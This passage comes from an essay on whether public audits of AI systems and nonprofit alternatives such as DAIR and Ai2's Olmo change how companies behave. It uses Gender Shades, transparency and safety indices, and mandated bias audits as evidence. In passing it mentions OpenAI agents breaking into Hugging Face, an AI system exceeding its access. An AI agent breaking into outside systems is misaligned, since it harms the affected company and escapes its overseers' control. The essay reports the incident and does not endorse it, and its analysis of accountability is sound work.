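It also responds to the objections that Demski faced. On speed, it argues that definitions and impossibility proofs should help with current systems before any complete solution exists. On adoption, it points out that safety concerns already delay the release of frontier models, so a method that provides more assurance without making a model less useful could save a developer money. As with CFCs, this incentive depends on someone else's willingness to restrict the existing product, because a lab that can release its model without a guarantee has much less reason to pay for one.

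## The case for doing both, and the case for restricting AI instead

RESI calls for new designs because testing cannot rule out some failures. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru has a more practical complaint, that testing takes up time people could spend building something else.

Gebru co-wrote Gender Shades and joined Google in 2018 to work on AI ethics. She lost her job there in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. In *Finding an Alternate Way Forward with AI*, published in Communications of the ACM, she argued that laws that react to harm don't slow companies down, because by the time a company changes course it has moved on to something the law doesn't cover. She added that critics are "too bogged down trying to show the harm" to imagine what they want to build. She concluded that people have to both slow companies down and "invest in alternative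 futures".

Slowing a company down is somewhat different from exposing its failures. Gebru wants the law to make technology companies prove that their products are harmless, instead of leaving the public to prove that they are harmful. Companies would then pay for much of the testing that nonprofits do now, and researchers would have more time to build. Until such a law exists, somebody has to collect evidence of harm, and publishing it is one of the few ways outsiders can slow a company.

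She also doubts that repairs go far enough. In a 2017 talk, she used seat belts as an example of a safety measure that an industry had resisted. She told Navaroli (2025), in *Through to Thriving*, that she would now talk about how cars came to dominate transport when people can ride a bus or a train without learning to drive. A campaign for seat belts saves lives, but it doesn't change the decision to build everything around cars.

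### How DAIR divides its work

In December 2021 Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), a nonprofit that does both kinds of work. It started with $3.7 million from foundations, according to Tech Brew's *Timnit Gebru debuts DAIR* (2021). DAIR's *Projects* lists nine projects on the harms of AI systems and six on alternative technology. Another three collect data that marginalised groups can use in campaigns, and four develop ways of doing research without exploiting the people involved. About 40 percent of the projects therefore work on exposing harms and a little over a quarter on alternatives, though these shares don't show how much money or staff time each project gets.

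DAIR and the Weizenbaum Institute's *Data Workers' Inquiry* is one of the exposure projects. In it, people who label data for AI companies investigate their own workplaces and publish the results as reports, animations and documentaries. Topics include psychological and sexual abuse and attempts to form unions.

Other work is harder to classify, such as a project that built an AI tool and used it to expose a harm that AI had not caused. Raesetje Sefala, a DAIR fellow who grew up in a segregated South African township, led the project, which labelled satellite photographs of neighbourhoods. Dylan Baker and Alex Hanna, also of DAIR, wrote in Stanford Social Innovation Review that planners could use the data to learn which policies had reversed the effects of apartheid. One analysis suggested that in a region with many poor residents, most of the vacant land had become housing for wealthy people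 between 2011 and 2017.

On the building side, DAIR is incubating a group of small companies and organisations that make translation and speech software for African languages. DAIR's *Huniki Federation* lists Lesan, Ghana NLP and Khaya AI among the members. Each member concentrates on a few languages and can share data with the others while staying independent. The plan is for customers to reach all their products through one interface.

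### One organisation or several

The Huniki Federation grew out of an attempt to expose harm. During the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region in 2020 and 2021, Gebru saw hateful posts spreading in Tigrinya, her first language, and had little success getting platforms to act on them. She told Navaroli that her team had to work on language technology before it could even analyse what was happening on social media. Auditors of English-language chatbots can take such software for granted, but a group working in a language that large companies neglect may have to build tools before it can expose anything. Speakers of the language may then want to use those tools too.

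Builders can also learn from failures what to avoid. In an interview for the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, Gebru described errors by Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, which in one case transcribed a remark about a man's necklace as a statement that he had killed people with a knife. Older speech recognition software misheard words, she said, but did not invent whole passages. She blames the use of one large model for many tasks and favours tools with a single defined purpose. One bad transcript isn't enough to confirm the cause, but builders can still design against that specific fault.

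Builders also learn which claims need testing. When Meta announced a model that it said could translate 200 languages, including 55 African ones, investors told some small language-technology companies to close, saying Meta had solved the problem. DAIR now documents the harm such claims do to speakers of less common languages. The small companies know where a general model is likely to fail in their own languages, and they have a strong reason to test it because investors who believe Meta's claim won't fund them.

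That reason is also the trouble with combining the two. Asmelash Teka Hadgu, who co-founded Lesan, is a DAIR fellow and has spoken on its behalf about how to evaluate language models. The MacArthur Foundation, one of DAIR's main funders, reports in *Building a more equitable AI design for underrepresented languages* that Lesan's Amharic and Tigrinya translations outperform those of Google and Microsoft. The result may well be right, as Lesan pays local people for dialects and colloquial speech unavailable online. But Lesan, DAIR and the foundation all benefit from it. A sceptical reader would want someone else to choose the test sentences, which would cost little compared with building the software.

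Donors create another conflict. Tech Brew quotes Gebru's worry that if she antagonises a potential funder, "it is not only my job on the line" but her colleagues' jobs too. If an organisation both audits and builds, an audit that offends a donor could also end an unrelated building project. DAIR planned to become more independent by earning money from consulting, which would reduce its reliance on foundations. But an auditor with paying clients has to worry about offending those clients.

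The two activities also need different people. An auditor has to choose a fair sample of questions, document the answers and deal with lawyers and regulators. A builder has to collect training data, run large computers and keep a product working for years. Builders of general-purpose models can cost far more to hire. According to tax filing figures reproduced in ProPublica's *The Allen Institute For Artificial Intelligence*, the institute paid eight officers and senior staff more than $700,000 each in 2024, so AlgorithmWatch's entire income would cover two or three of them.

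Separate organisations can still learn from each other by sharing a project, as DAIR and the Weizenbaum Institute do, or by publishing material that others can use. For widely used chatbots, staying separate seems better than merging, because auditors can find most common failures from outside and readers would distrust a test run by a competitor. The case for combining is much stronger for languages like Tigrinya, because few people can do either job and auditors need software that nobody else has made.

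### Comparing the money

Most auditing groups and builders rely on donations, and some ask the same donors. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* reports that a fund set up by ten foundations gave $500,000 each to ten organisations in its first round, including DAIR, AI Now and the Pulitzer Center, which supports journalists who report on AI. DAIR does both auditing and building, and received the same amount as groups that do only one. If that is usual, two specialised groups might raise more than a combined one, but a single round of grants is weak evidence.

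Other figures come from individual grants. Ford Foundation's *General Support* and MacArthur Foundation's *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* record funding for DAIR. MacArthur Foundation's *Assessing AI's Service to Humanity* records funding for the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which studies the harms of AI systems.

| Organisation | Main activity | Amount | What the figure covers |
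|---|---|---|---|
| AlgorithmWatch | Exposure | About €2 million | All income, 2025 |
| AI Accountability Lab | Exposure | $400,000 | One funder, since 2024 |
| DAIR | Both | $1.25 million | One Ford grant, January 2025 to September 2026 |
| DAIR | Both | $800,000 | One MacArthur grant, 22 months from 2025 |
| LawZero | Building | Nearly $30 million | Starting funds, 2025 |
| Allen Institute for AI | Building | $145.4 million | All spending, 2024 |

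Only the figures for AlgorithmWatch and the Allen Institute cover a whole organisation for a year. The comparison is still rough, because one figure is income and the other is spending, and they are for different years and in different currencies. On these figures, the Allen Institute, which builds AI systems, is more than 60 times as large. But its figure also covers other research, such as computer vision, so it overstates what the institute spends on its fully open language models.

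The grants are only a minimum for what an organisation received. Spread evenly, the two DAIR grants in the table come to about $1.15 million a year, and DAIR has other donors. Its earliest accounts would be hard to compare with other organisations' because it began as a project of another nonprofit, Code for Science and Society (SiliconANGLE, 2021). LawZero's figure is its initial funding rather than an annual budget.

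The gap still gives a donor much more influence over how much auditing gets done than over how much building gets done at the Allen Institute's scale. A grant of $500,000 would cover little more than a day of the institute's spending, but it would increase AlgorithmWatch's annual income by more than a fifth.

Building is not always so expensive, though. DAIR calculated that it could buy a small computing cluster for $400,000, while renting the same capacity from a cloud company would cost almost $2 million a year. The purchase price doesn't include electricity or repairs, and buying saves money only if the machines stay busy. But a foundation without the money to build a rival to ChatGPT could still buy a cluster for several small groups to use to train translation software.

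### How repairs could backfire

Some critics think exposure and alternatives can both make matters worse. Hanna, who became DAIR's director of research, gives an example related to Gender Shades. People may let a developer train facial recognition on their photographs so that it recognises darker-skinned women better, but someone can still use the improved system in racist or sexist ways. A company that has fixed its error rates may also find it easier to sell to the police. AI Now Institute's *Featured Research Areas* warns more generally that the emerging approach to AI accountability could entrench the industry's power and undercut structural solutions.

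The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, apply a similar worry to catastrophes. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk is safety equipment, but giving it to her does harm because it only lets her climb higher before she falls.

Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will occur.
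2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people should not provide the safety measures. The philosophers present this as a puzzle, where reasonable premises lead to a conclusion few people will accept, and ask their opponents to say which premise is false. Their argument concerns safety measures in general, but it also applies to exposing harms whenever an audit leads a company to repair a system and keep developing it.

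A repair that makes catastrophic failure less likely can still increase the expected damage. Suppose a system that has not yet failed has a 50 percent chance of failing each year, and the damage a failure would do starts at 1 unit in the first year and grows by half every year. If *p* is the yearly chance of failure and *g* is the yearly growth factor, the expected damage from the first failure is *p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)*g*), as long as (1 − *p*)*g* is below 1. Here that comes to 2 units. If a repair cuts the yearly chance to 40 percent, the first failure comes only half a year later on average, but the expected damage doubles to 4 units, because the system is more likely to last into later years, when a failure would do more damage.

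Optimists reject the first premise. If the chance of failure started at 50 percent and halved every year, the system would have a 29 percent chance of never failing, and the expected damage would fall to about 1 unit. The dispute is partly about whether safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that it can, for three reasons. Safety measures depend on people and equipment that can fail. Near-perfect safety requires fine control, while almost any misuse of great power does damage. Even if safety and danger stayed evenly matched on average, danger would sometimes get ahead, with worse results as AI became more powerful.

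The calculation also assumes that the first failure ends the climb. If companies instead rebuild after each disaster and AI keeps growing more powerful at the same rate, what matters is the total damage from all the failures. Cutting the yearly chance of failure from 50 to 40 percent then reduces the expected total over any fixed period by a fifth. Cappelen and colleagues consider the reply that people might learn from failures, and answer that if their reasoning is right about one climb, it is right about each of them. But that holds only if a fall sends the climber back to the ground, because a climber who carries on from the height she fell from is better off with the chalk.

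This seriously weakens the argument as a guide to action. Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. Anyone who withheld a repair to bring the first failure forward would be accepting a disaster on that scale in the hope that the world would then stop developing more powerful AI. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without killing anyone, and the industry kept developing more powerful systems.

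The argument also doesn't apply to most audits. Cappelen and colleagues have no objection to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time. Correcting a chatbot's answers about voting deadlines is similar, unless the correction helps the chatbot's maker build something much more powerful.

They also discuss handles attached to the rock, which make a fall less likely and also let the climber slow herself if she falls. In the example above, a repair that cut the yearly chance of failure to 40 percent and also halved the damage from any failure would bring the expected damage back to 2 units, so it would at least do no harm. A funder who takes the argument seriously could therefore favour repairs that limit the damage, such as restricting which outside systems an AI agent can reach.

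Cappelen and colleagues suggest that AI that seems safe will attract more investment and so develop faster. Quietly repairing a fault could have this effect. When an audit is published, investors and governments also learn that the fault existed, so exposing a fault is less likely to backfire than privately advising its developer.

### Restricting AI first

Safer alternatives can backfire by adding another competitor to the AI race. Safety-focused labs are the usual example. In the discussion of *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a post about how to avoid an AI catastrophe, one participant accuses Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of helping to create the race that the company uses to justify its actions.

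The post describes two plans. Under the first, governments agree to stop the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and humanity builds it safely later. Under the second, people try to make the arrival of superintelligence go well even if the race continues. The post favours the first plan but presents the two as compatible, since someone can work on one and be glad that others are working on the other. According to the post, which gives no figures, the second gets much more funding. If so, even a donor who expects a campaign for restrictions to fail might reasonably fund one, because an extra dollar could do more where few others are giving.

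People who don't expect such a catastrophe also want to slow companies down. Timnit Gebru told Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, that she thinks billionaires use the industry's warnings of human extinction to argue that they should control AI. Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) reports her view that technology leaders are lobbying to police themselves and avoid liability under existing laws. She prefers the phrase "faulty, unreliable systems". That description fits the errors on voting better than it fits agents that can break into another company, but a system can be both unreliable and dangerous.

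The two groups would restrict different things. People who fear extinction want to stop companies from training much more powerful general-purpose systems. Gebru wants companies to answer for the products they already sell. She also opposes building a smaller or cheaper ChatGPT, because she doesn't see why people need chatbots at all.

One reply to both groups is that restrictions need evidence. The United States banned most CFC spray cans after scientists warned about the ozone layer, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol after others found the hole in it. A participant in the discussion of *Plan 1 and Plan 2* lists reasons people hesitate to support a pause in AI development, including that world leaders may never agree to one until they see frightening demonstrations, that a long pause could become unstable, and that the bureaucracy to enforce it could stifle useful work. Exposure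 can help with the first problem, because a documented failure gives a legislator something specific to prevent, but it can't show that governments would enforce a pause well.

Even if a law made companies prove their products safe, officials would still need auditors to check those proofs, because without independent tests they could only take the companies' word.

The other reply is that people will still want something to use. A ban is easier to pass and enforce when a substitute exists, as the spray-can makers found. The substitute does not have to be AI. Baker and Hanna suggest that funders ask whether a problem needs AI at all, or whether a simpler tool would work better. A voter who can't trust a chatbot about a registration deadline can check the election office's website, but someone who speaks only Tigrinya and needs a document translated has fewer choices.

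Funders can support some alternatives without adding to the AI race. Lesan's translation software does not need a frontier model, and a limit on training more powerful general-purpose systems would not affect it. The limit also would not affect the software that produced risk scores for defendants in Broward County, so someone would still need to investigate such systems on behalf of the people they harm.

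## Does public exposure change what companies do?

Investigating a risk-scoring system helps the people it harms only if somebody then changes the system or stops using it. Few auditors have gone back to check whether this happened. The best-measured case is still Gender Shades, which tested commercial software from 2017. Much of the later evidence comes from scorecards, which mostly track what companies disclose and promise rather than how their products behave.

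### Gender Shades and its re-audit

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, maker of Face++. Each product classified the face in a photograph as male or female. Other developers could build these products into their own apps, so a fault in one product could affect many apps. Buolamwini and Gebru used only the access an ordinary developer would have.

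The researchers first had to make a better set of photographs. Some commonly used sets had as few as 5.4 percent darker-skinned faces. If darker-skinned women make up 2 percent of a test and the software misjudges a third of them, they add only about 0.7 percentage points to its overall error rate, which a developer could easily miss. The new set showed members of parliament from several countries. Women made up 44.6 percent of it and people with darker skin 46.4 percent, and a dermatologist classified the skin types. The researchers could then compare darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

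The researchers timed their disclosure using a practice from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and publishes after a fixed period. On December 19, 2017, they sent the three companies a version of the paper that named none of them. On February 9, 2018, The New York Times reported the results and named the companies. Because the audit covered several companies, each knew customers could compare it with its rivals.

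Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions by then, and nobody had given them the photographs in the meantime. The re-audit added Amazon and Kairos, a small facial recognition company. In the table, the gap is a product's highest error rate for any group minus its lowest, in percentage points.

| Company | Days from notice to new version | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
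|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 66 | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.71 |
| Microsoft | 189 | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.52 |
| Face++ | 190 | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Kairos | Not in first audit | Unknown | 6.6% | Unknown | 22.5 |
| Amazon | Not in first audit | Unknown | 8.7% | Unknown | 31.37 |

Error rates fell most for darker-skinned women, by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points at the three companies. Amazon's system still misclassified 31.37 percent of them and Kairos's 22.5 percent, while neither made any mistakes on lighter-skinned men.

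IBM was the first company to respond, but it fixed the least. It released a new version the day before the researchers presented their paper at a conference. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46 percent for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the test, counting only the answers in which its software was at least 99 percent confident. The re-audit found an error rate of 16.97 percent. Without the re-audit, outsiders would have had only IBM's figure.

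### How much the audit caused

The comparison with Amazon and Kairos, which the researchers did not expose, is weak evidence about the effect of exposure because nobody measured either company in 2017. To estimate that effect, one would subtract the improvement at these two companies from the improvement at the three exposed companies over the same period, but the improvement at Amazon and Kairos is unknown.

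The published figures don't show how much of the named companies' progress came from exposure, because they don't establish Amazon's error rate in 2017. If its software misjudged 50 percent of darker-skinned women that year, the rate expected from guessing, it then improved by almost 19 points without being named, slightly more than the least improved of the named companies. If its error rate was 31 percent all along, exposure could explain nearly all of the named companies' progress.

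The companies also differed in other ways. Buolamwini and Gebru chose theirs partly for market share. Raji and Buolamwini added Amazon because it was promoting its software to the police, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to Gender Shades. Kairos had therefore faced some of the pressure too, and if that led it to improve, the comparison understates the effect of exposure.

There is other evidence that the audit mattered. IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their new versions. In August 2018, Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, still had overall error rates similar to those of the named companies 15 months earlier, although by then their rivals had shown that much better results were possible. The large gains for darker-skinned women are weaker evidence than they seem. The products already made almost no mistakes on lighter-skinned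 men, so any general upgrade would have helped other groups more. The audit probably led the companies to fix their products sooner and to focus on the groups with the most errors, but how much of the improvement it caused is unknown.

The repairs were also narrow. In 2019, NIST tested 189 algorithms and found large racial differences in another task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. A company could therefore sell software that guessed gender well but still confused one Black woman with another. IBM also tried to improve its data by collecting Flickr photographs of people who had not agreed to appear in a facial recognition dataset.

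Politics had more to do with what happened to the products later. Campaigners and legislators used the Gender Shades figures in letters to Amazon and federal agencies, and cities including San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville restricted or banned facial recognition. In June 2020, during nationwide protests over racial equity, IBM left the market. Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not let the police use its own until a federal law regulated the technology. In 2022, Microsoft announced that it would retire the function that Gender Shades had tested, along with others that guessed people's age and emotions.

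The protests are the obvious explanation for the timing in 2020, since all three companies had kept selling facial recognition through two years of criticism. But the audit had given campaigners specific numbers to use once there was political pressure to act, and it may have done more good that way than by prompting the repairs.

### Grading companies on openness

A repeated scorecard should avoid the problem with Amazon and Kairos, because the graders measure every company each time. That works only if they keep asking the same questions of the same companies.

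The Foundation Model Transparency Index grades developers of general-purpose AI on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, such as where their training data came from and how much energy training used. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores of 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. At face value, the industry became much more open in one year and lost most of that gain the next.

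The rise was partly real. The researchers asked the same 100 questions in 2023 and 2024 but changed how they collected the answers. In 2023 they searched for public information about ten companies. In 2024 they asked companies to write their own reports, and the 14 that did so published new information on an average of 16.6 questions each. Few scorecards have had such a demonstrably direct effect, since the companies disclosed this information in reports they wrote for the index. Some of the disclosures were easy to make. For example, several companies clarified that they did not use human labour to create training data.

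The fall is harder to interpret, because the researchers rewrote most of the test. In 2025 they kept only nine questions unchanged, added 55 new ones, and made the rest by modifying, merging or splitting earlier questions. Some questions became stricter. For example, companies used to earn a point for clearly describing several things their model could do, even if the description was incomplete, but now they had to list the abilities they had specifically trained it for.

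Fewer companies also cooperated. The researchers contacted 23 companies, and only seven wrote reports. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined, and one company said its team was too busy. The researchers compiled reports for another six they considered too important to leave out. The companies that wrote their own reports scored 54 on average, and the other six scored 25. Part of that difference arises because a company can disclose new information in its own report, while outside researchers can only find what is already public.

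The list of companies also changed. Wan and colleagues give enough figures to work out both scores for eight of the nine companies graded in both years. Those eight averaged about 53 in 2024 and 47 in 2025, a drop of 6 points rather than 17. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged between 21 and 22. Most of the apparent drop in openness therefore came from grading different companies.

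Even the 6-point drop reflects both less disclosure and harder questions, and individual companies' scores changed very differently. IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, from 56 to 72. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral, a French developer, from 55 to 18.

Some companies clearly became more secretive. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing supplier in 2024 but did not answer the same question in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Mistral submitted an open-weight model to the index in 2024 but lost a point in 2025 because the flagship model that the researchers graded was closed.

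These companies had reasons to disclose less, and a scorecard could hardly outweigh them. Copyright holders were suing AI developers, so a detailed list of training data might help a plaintiff. Google explained that details of its computing power could help competitors work out its methods. Wan and colleagues also found that five of the largest US developers, all members of the same industry body, scored in the middle, and suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but see little reason to aim for a high one.

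The type of customer may explain the exceptions. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68, compared with about 30 for those that serve both businesses and consumers. A bank that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has a reason to ask about the training data. IBM also had less to protect, because its model cost about $10 million to build, a small fraction of the cost of a leading system.

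### Grades and broken pledges

The Future of Life Institute has kept the method behind its AI Safety Index more consistent. The July 2026 edition reused 35 of the 37 indicators from the previous winter's edition, and most of the same experts did the grading. Anthropic stayed at C+ and Google DeepMind at C. Meta improved from D to D+, while xAI and DeepSeek dropped from D to F.

Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI's average of 2.28 is so close to a grade boundary that the report lists it as C in one place and C+ in another. xAI's fall is larger but has several possible causes. One of the two new indicators covers serious incidents, and experts criticised xAI over reports that its chatbot Grok had generated sexual images of minors. The company also failed to return the institute's survey for the first time since the first edition. A company that withholds information can lose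 marks even if its practices haven't changed, because the experts have less evidence to give credit for.

The index is more informative about particular promises. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all made some form of commitment to stop developing or releasing a system that approached a dangerous limit, even if competitors did not. By mid-2026, all four had weakened or dropped their commitments. Anthropic, for example, had replaced a commitment to pause with one to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors were doing. One expert on the panel objected that companies now excused themselves from strict rules whenever their rivals did not follow similar ones.

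Public grading by outsiders did not stop any of the four companies from making these changes, although nobody knows whether they would have retreated further without it. The penalty was also small. Anthropic kept its overall grade and first place because the index averages its safety framework with five other areas, so a customer who looked only at the overall grade would not have seen the change.

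Governments seem to have had more influence on what companies published. The institute reports that five of the nine companies published or updated safety frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. Those documents often lacked measurable limits or independent audits. Axios interprets the index as a sign that the voluntary system is weakening before governments have created a lasting replacement.

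The institute did get five leading companies to answer its survey for the winter edition, according to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), and five also responded for the July 2026 edition. Their answers give outsiders information they would not otherwise have, but the institute can't check most of it and has to assume that official reports are true.

### Audits required by law

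A government can require audits rather than rely on voluntary ones, which companies can ignore. New York City tried this with Local Law 144, which it began enforcing in July 2023. Employers may use certain kinds of software to screen candidates for jobs or promotions only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software.

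The auditor compares selection rates between the sexes and between ethnic groups, as under the four-fifths rule, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a poor result and keep using the software, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18 and notices to candidates from only 13. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) observes that the law's wording gives companies a lot of discretion to decide whether it covers their software. An outsider who finds no report therefore can't tell whether the employer broke the law, decided that its software was exempt or had no such software.

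Enforcement has been weak too. The city relied largely on complaints, but applicants seldom know which software rejected them. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. A legal duty to audit changes little if companies can decide that it doesn't apply to them and officials rarely challenge them.

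### When an audit gives false assurance

A weak audit can be worse than none if it leads people to trust a faulty system. Jin and colleagues studied how this could happen in US criminal courts. Forensic laboratories use software to interpret samples that may contain DNA from several people. The software compares the probability of the evidence if the suspect contributed to the sample with its probability if only unknown people did. One of the two leading programs has been used in more than 690,000 cases worldwide.

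A laboratory has to test the software before using it in casework, and a 2020 standard, ASB 018, sets out how. The standard is meant to make laboratories find out where the software fails and restrict its use accordingly. For instance, a laboratory might find that results become unreliable when a sample contains very little DNA or DNA from too many people.

Jin and colleagues examined five published test reports. All five could pass as compliant with the standard, but none used the errors it found to set such limits. The reports also left out details that an outsider would need to check their claims. The standard allowed this because it told laboratories to "address" or "consider" various matters without specifying how much testing that involved. Meanwhile, a federal judge had counted compliance with the relevant standards in favour of admitting one program's results as evidence.

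Five reports are a small sample, and the laboratories had an interest in the results because they wanted to use the software they were testing. The same research also contains examples of testing that worked. In two federal cases, the laboratory had clearly stated the range in which it had shown that the software performed acceptably, and judges excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside that range.

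Companies' descriptions of their own products can also reassure people without telling them much. In *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues studied 39 fact sheets that vendors had completed about AI systems for US local governments, and interviewed 19 vendors and officials. Officials often wanted the sheets to help them assess risks, while vendors often treated them as marketing. The coalition of public agencies that collects the sheets requires vendors to complete one before they can join or sell to its members, but it mostly checks that they have answered every question. Vendors therefore have little reason to admit weaknesses in their products.

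Kuehnert and colleagues still think the sheets are useful for starting a conversation between a vendor and a buyer. The danger is that a buyer may treat a completed sheet as proof that someone has tested the system. Compliant laboratory reports and published bias audits carry the same danger, which gives auditors a reason to state prominently what they did not test.

### Two recent responses to exposure

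Since 2024, outside groups have pressed AI companies to publish their rules for protecting employees who report dangers. OpenAI had required departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements to keep their vested shares. The Information reports that the company dropped this requirement after a public row in May 2024. According to *Call on AI Companies Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies*, the row also led OpenAI to publish its whistleblowing policy, which no other major AI company had done. The campaign cited the AI Safety Index's finding that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Mistral had no public policy.

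Anthropic still had no published whistleblowing policy in November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), although it told the institute in a survey that it planned to share more soon. By July 2026 it had published one, and OpenAI had expanded its own from 3 pages to 13. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a Berlin group that had run the campaign and reviewed OpenAI's old policy, judged that the new one significantly or partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical.

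This is fairly good evidence that detailed criticism can change a document, since the group had published its recommendations and could check the new text against them. But OpenAI also had a legal reason to revise its policy, because California's law on frontier developers protects employees who report serious risks. Anthropic may have been planning to publish before anyone graded it. The group was also judging the success of its own campaign, and "partly addressed" is loose enough to allow a generous assessment.

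A better policy may not protect employees who raise concerns, either. The Future of Life Institute's experts found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had treated such employees in ways that did not match the companies' written policies. Even the best policies scored at or near zero on how the company would investigate reports and check that its reporting system worked. One unnamed company responded to the campaign for companies to publish their policies by sending a cease-and-desist letter.

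In the autumn 2026 test of chatbots' voting answers, Microsoft's Copilot gave wrong or outdated information one time in four. McQue reports that Microsoft later said it had improved Copilot's election answers. This case is closer to a product repair, but Microsoft had good reasons to update the answers before an election anyway, and a chatbot that searches the web may improve when election offices correct their own pages. Only repeating the test could show whether the error rate fell.

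In the 2023 test by AI Forensics and AlgorithmWatch, a third of Copilot's answers contained errors. Three years after that widely published test, another group still found frequent mistakes of a similar kind, in a quarter of answers. The two tests used different questions in different countries, so comparing them can't establish whether the error rate fell.

Anthropic, whose chatbot did worse than Copilot, questioned the test instead. It said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because some of the testing used an interface meant for developers. The nonprofit replied that the ordinary website had given comparable results. Gender Shades was less open to this objection because it tested the interface the companies were selling. Auditors who want companies to fix problems rather than dispute the findings should test the version the public uses and record the settings.

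### Conditions for a response

Exposure seems most likely to work when the repair also makes the product easier to sell. Microsoft, IBM and Megvii reduced their systems' errors for darker-skinned women and made the systems more accurate overall, so they gave up very little. A company that pauses development while its rivals continue could lose customers and investors, and one that describes its training data could lose a lawsuit. Bad publicity would have to do a great deal of damage to persuade a company to take either step.

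The fault also has to be specific enough for the company to fix and for someone else to measure again. Engineers can work on closing a 34-point gap between two groups, but they cannot learn what to change from a C+ for safety practices. A precise target also makes it possible for a company to improve the measured result while neglecting related problems. Auditors can reduce this risk by keeping some test questions private and adding new ones each time, as long as they repeat enough old ones to compare results.

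Somebody with power over the company also has to care about the result. Business customers asked model developers for information, judges excluded DNA evidence, and city councils restricted facial recognition. The people a system harms are often not its customers, so an auditor working on their behalf should decide before starting which buyer, court or legislator could use the findings, and find out what evidence that audience needs.

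Better-designed audits could settle some of the remaining doubt quite cheaply. An auditor could test ten companies, publish the results for five chosen at random, and test all ten again six months later. The five unnamed companies would have the earlier measurement that Amazon and Kairos lacked. Their users would get no warning for six months, so this design would be wrong for faults that put people in immediate danger. The delay would do little harm for faults such as wrong opening hours or clumsy translations, and donors would learn how much improvement they had paid for.

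## Do nonprofit models change the industry?

Donors who fund an audit can have it repeated to see whether the product has improved, but they have no equivalent check when they fund a nonprofit to train a language model. Large companies can borrow a nonprofit's ideas without saying so, and a model with few users may still influence people who build bigger ones. Outsiders can measure how many people use nonprofit models, how well the models perform at release, and whether large companies adopt the methods or data behind them.

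The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) is the best test case because it is far better funded than LawZero or DAIR. If nonprofit models change the industry, Ai2's should be among the first to do so.

### What a fully open release contains

Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025, in sizes of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Ai2's paper *Olmo 3* calls the release a "model flow", meaning every stage, dataset and piece of software that went into the models. The researchers first trained a general model on trillions of *tokens*, the words and parts of words that the model reads. They trained it further on smaller, selected datasets and long documents. Then they made separate versions for chatting, for writing out reasoning before an answer, and for research on *reinforcement learning*, which is training by reward. Anyone can download the data and code for each stage, along with *checkpoints*, copies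 of the model saved during training.

Suppose a chatbot keeps giving voters the registration deadline from the last election. If the model is closed, outsiders can show that this happens and how often. If the weights are open, they can also look for the error inside the model and try to train it away. With a fully open model, they can search the training text for the old date, remove the pages that contain it, and train again from an earlier checkpoint to see whether those pages caused the error.

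Researchers have used Olmo in roughly this way. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* describes how Glenn Matlin and a co-author traced the model's social reasoning back to its training data and found that dialogue-heavy writing about people had an outsized influence. Yuan He at Oxford used the data to study why models treat equivalent facts differently depending on how often the names in them appear. Ai2 says outsiders have also used its material to find unintended behaviour, gaps in medical knowledge and reuse of human-written text.

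Wolfe points out in *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance* that the published material is enough to retrain the models from scratch. Google has done this with the 7-billion-parameter version on its own chips.

An auditor who discovers through this research why Olmo gets a drug's effects wrong has a good hypothesis about why ChatGPT makes the same mistake, but can't confirm it because OpenAI doesn't publish its training data.

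### Ai2 in 2026

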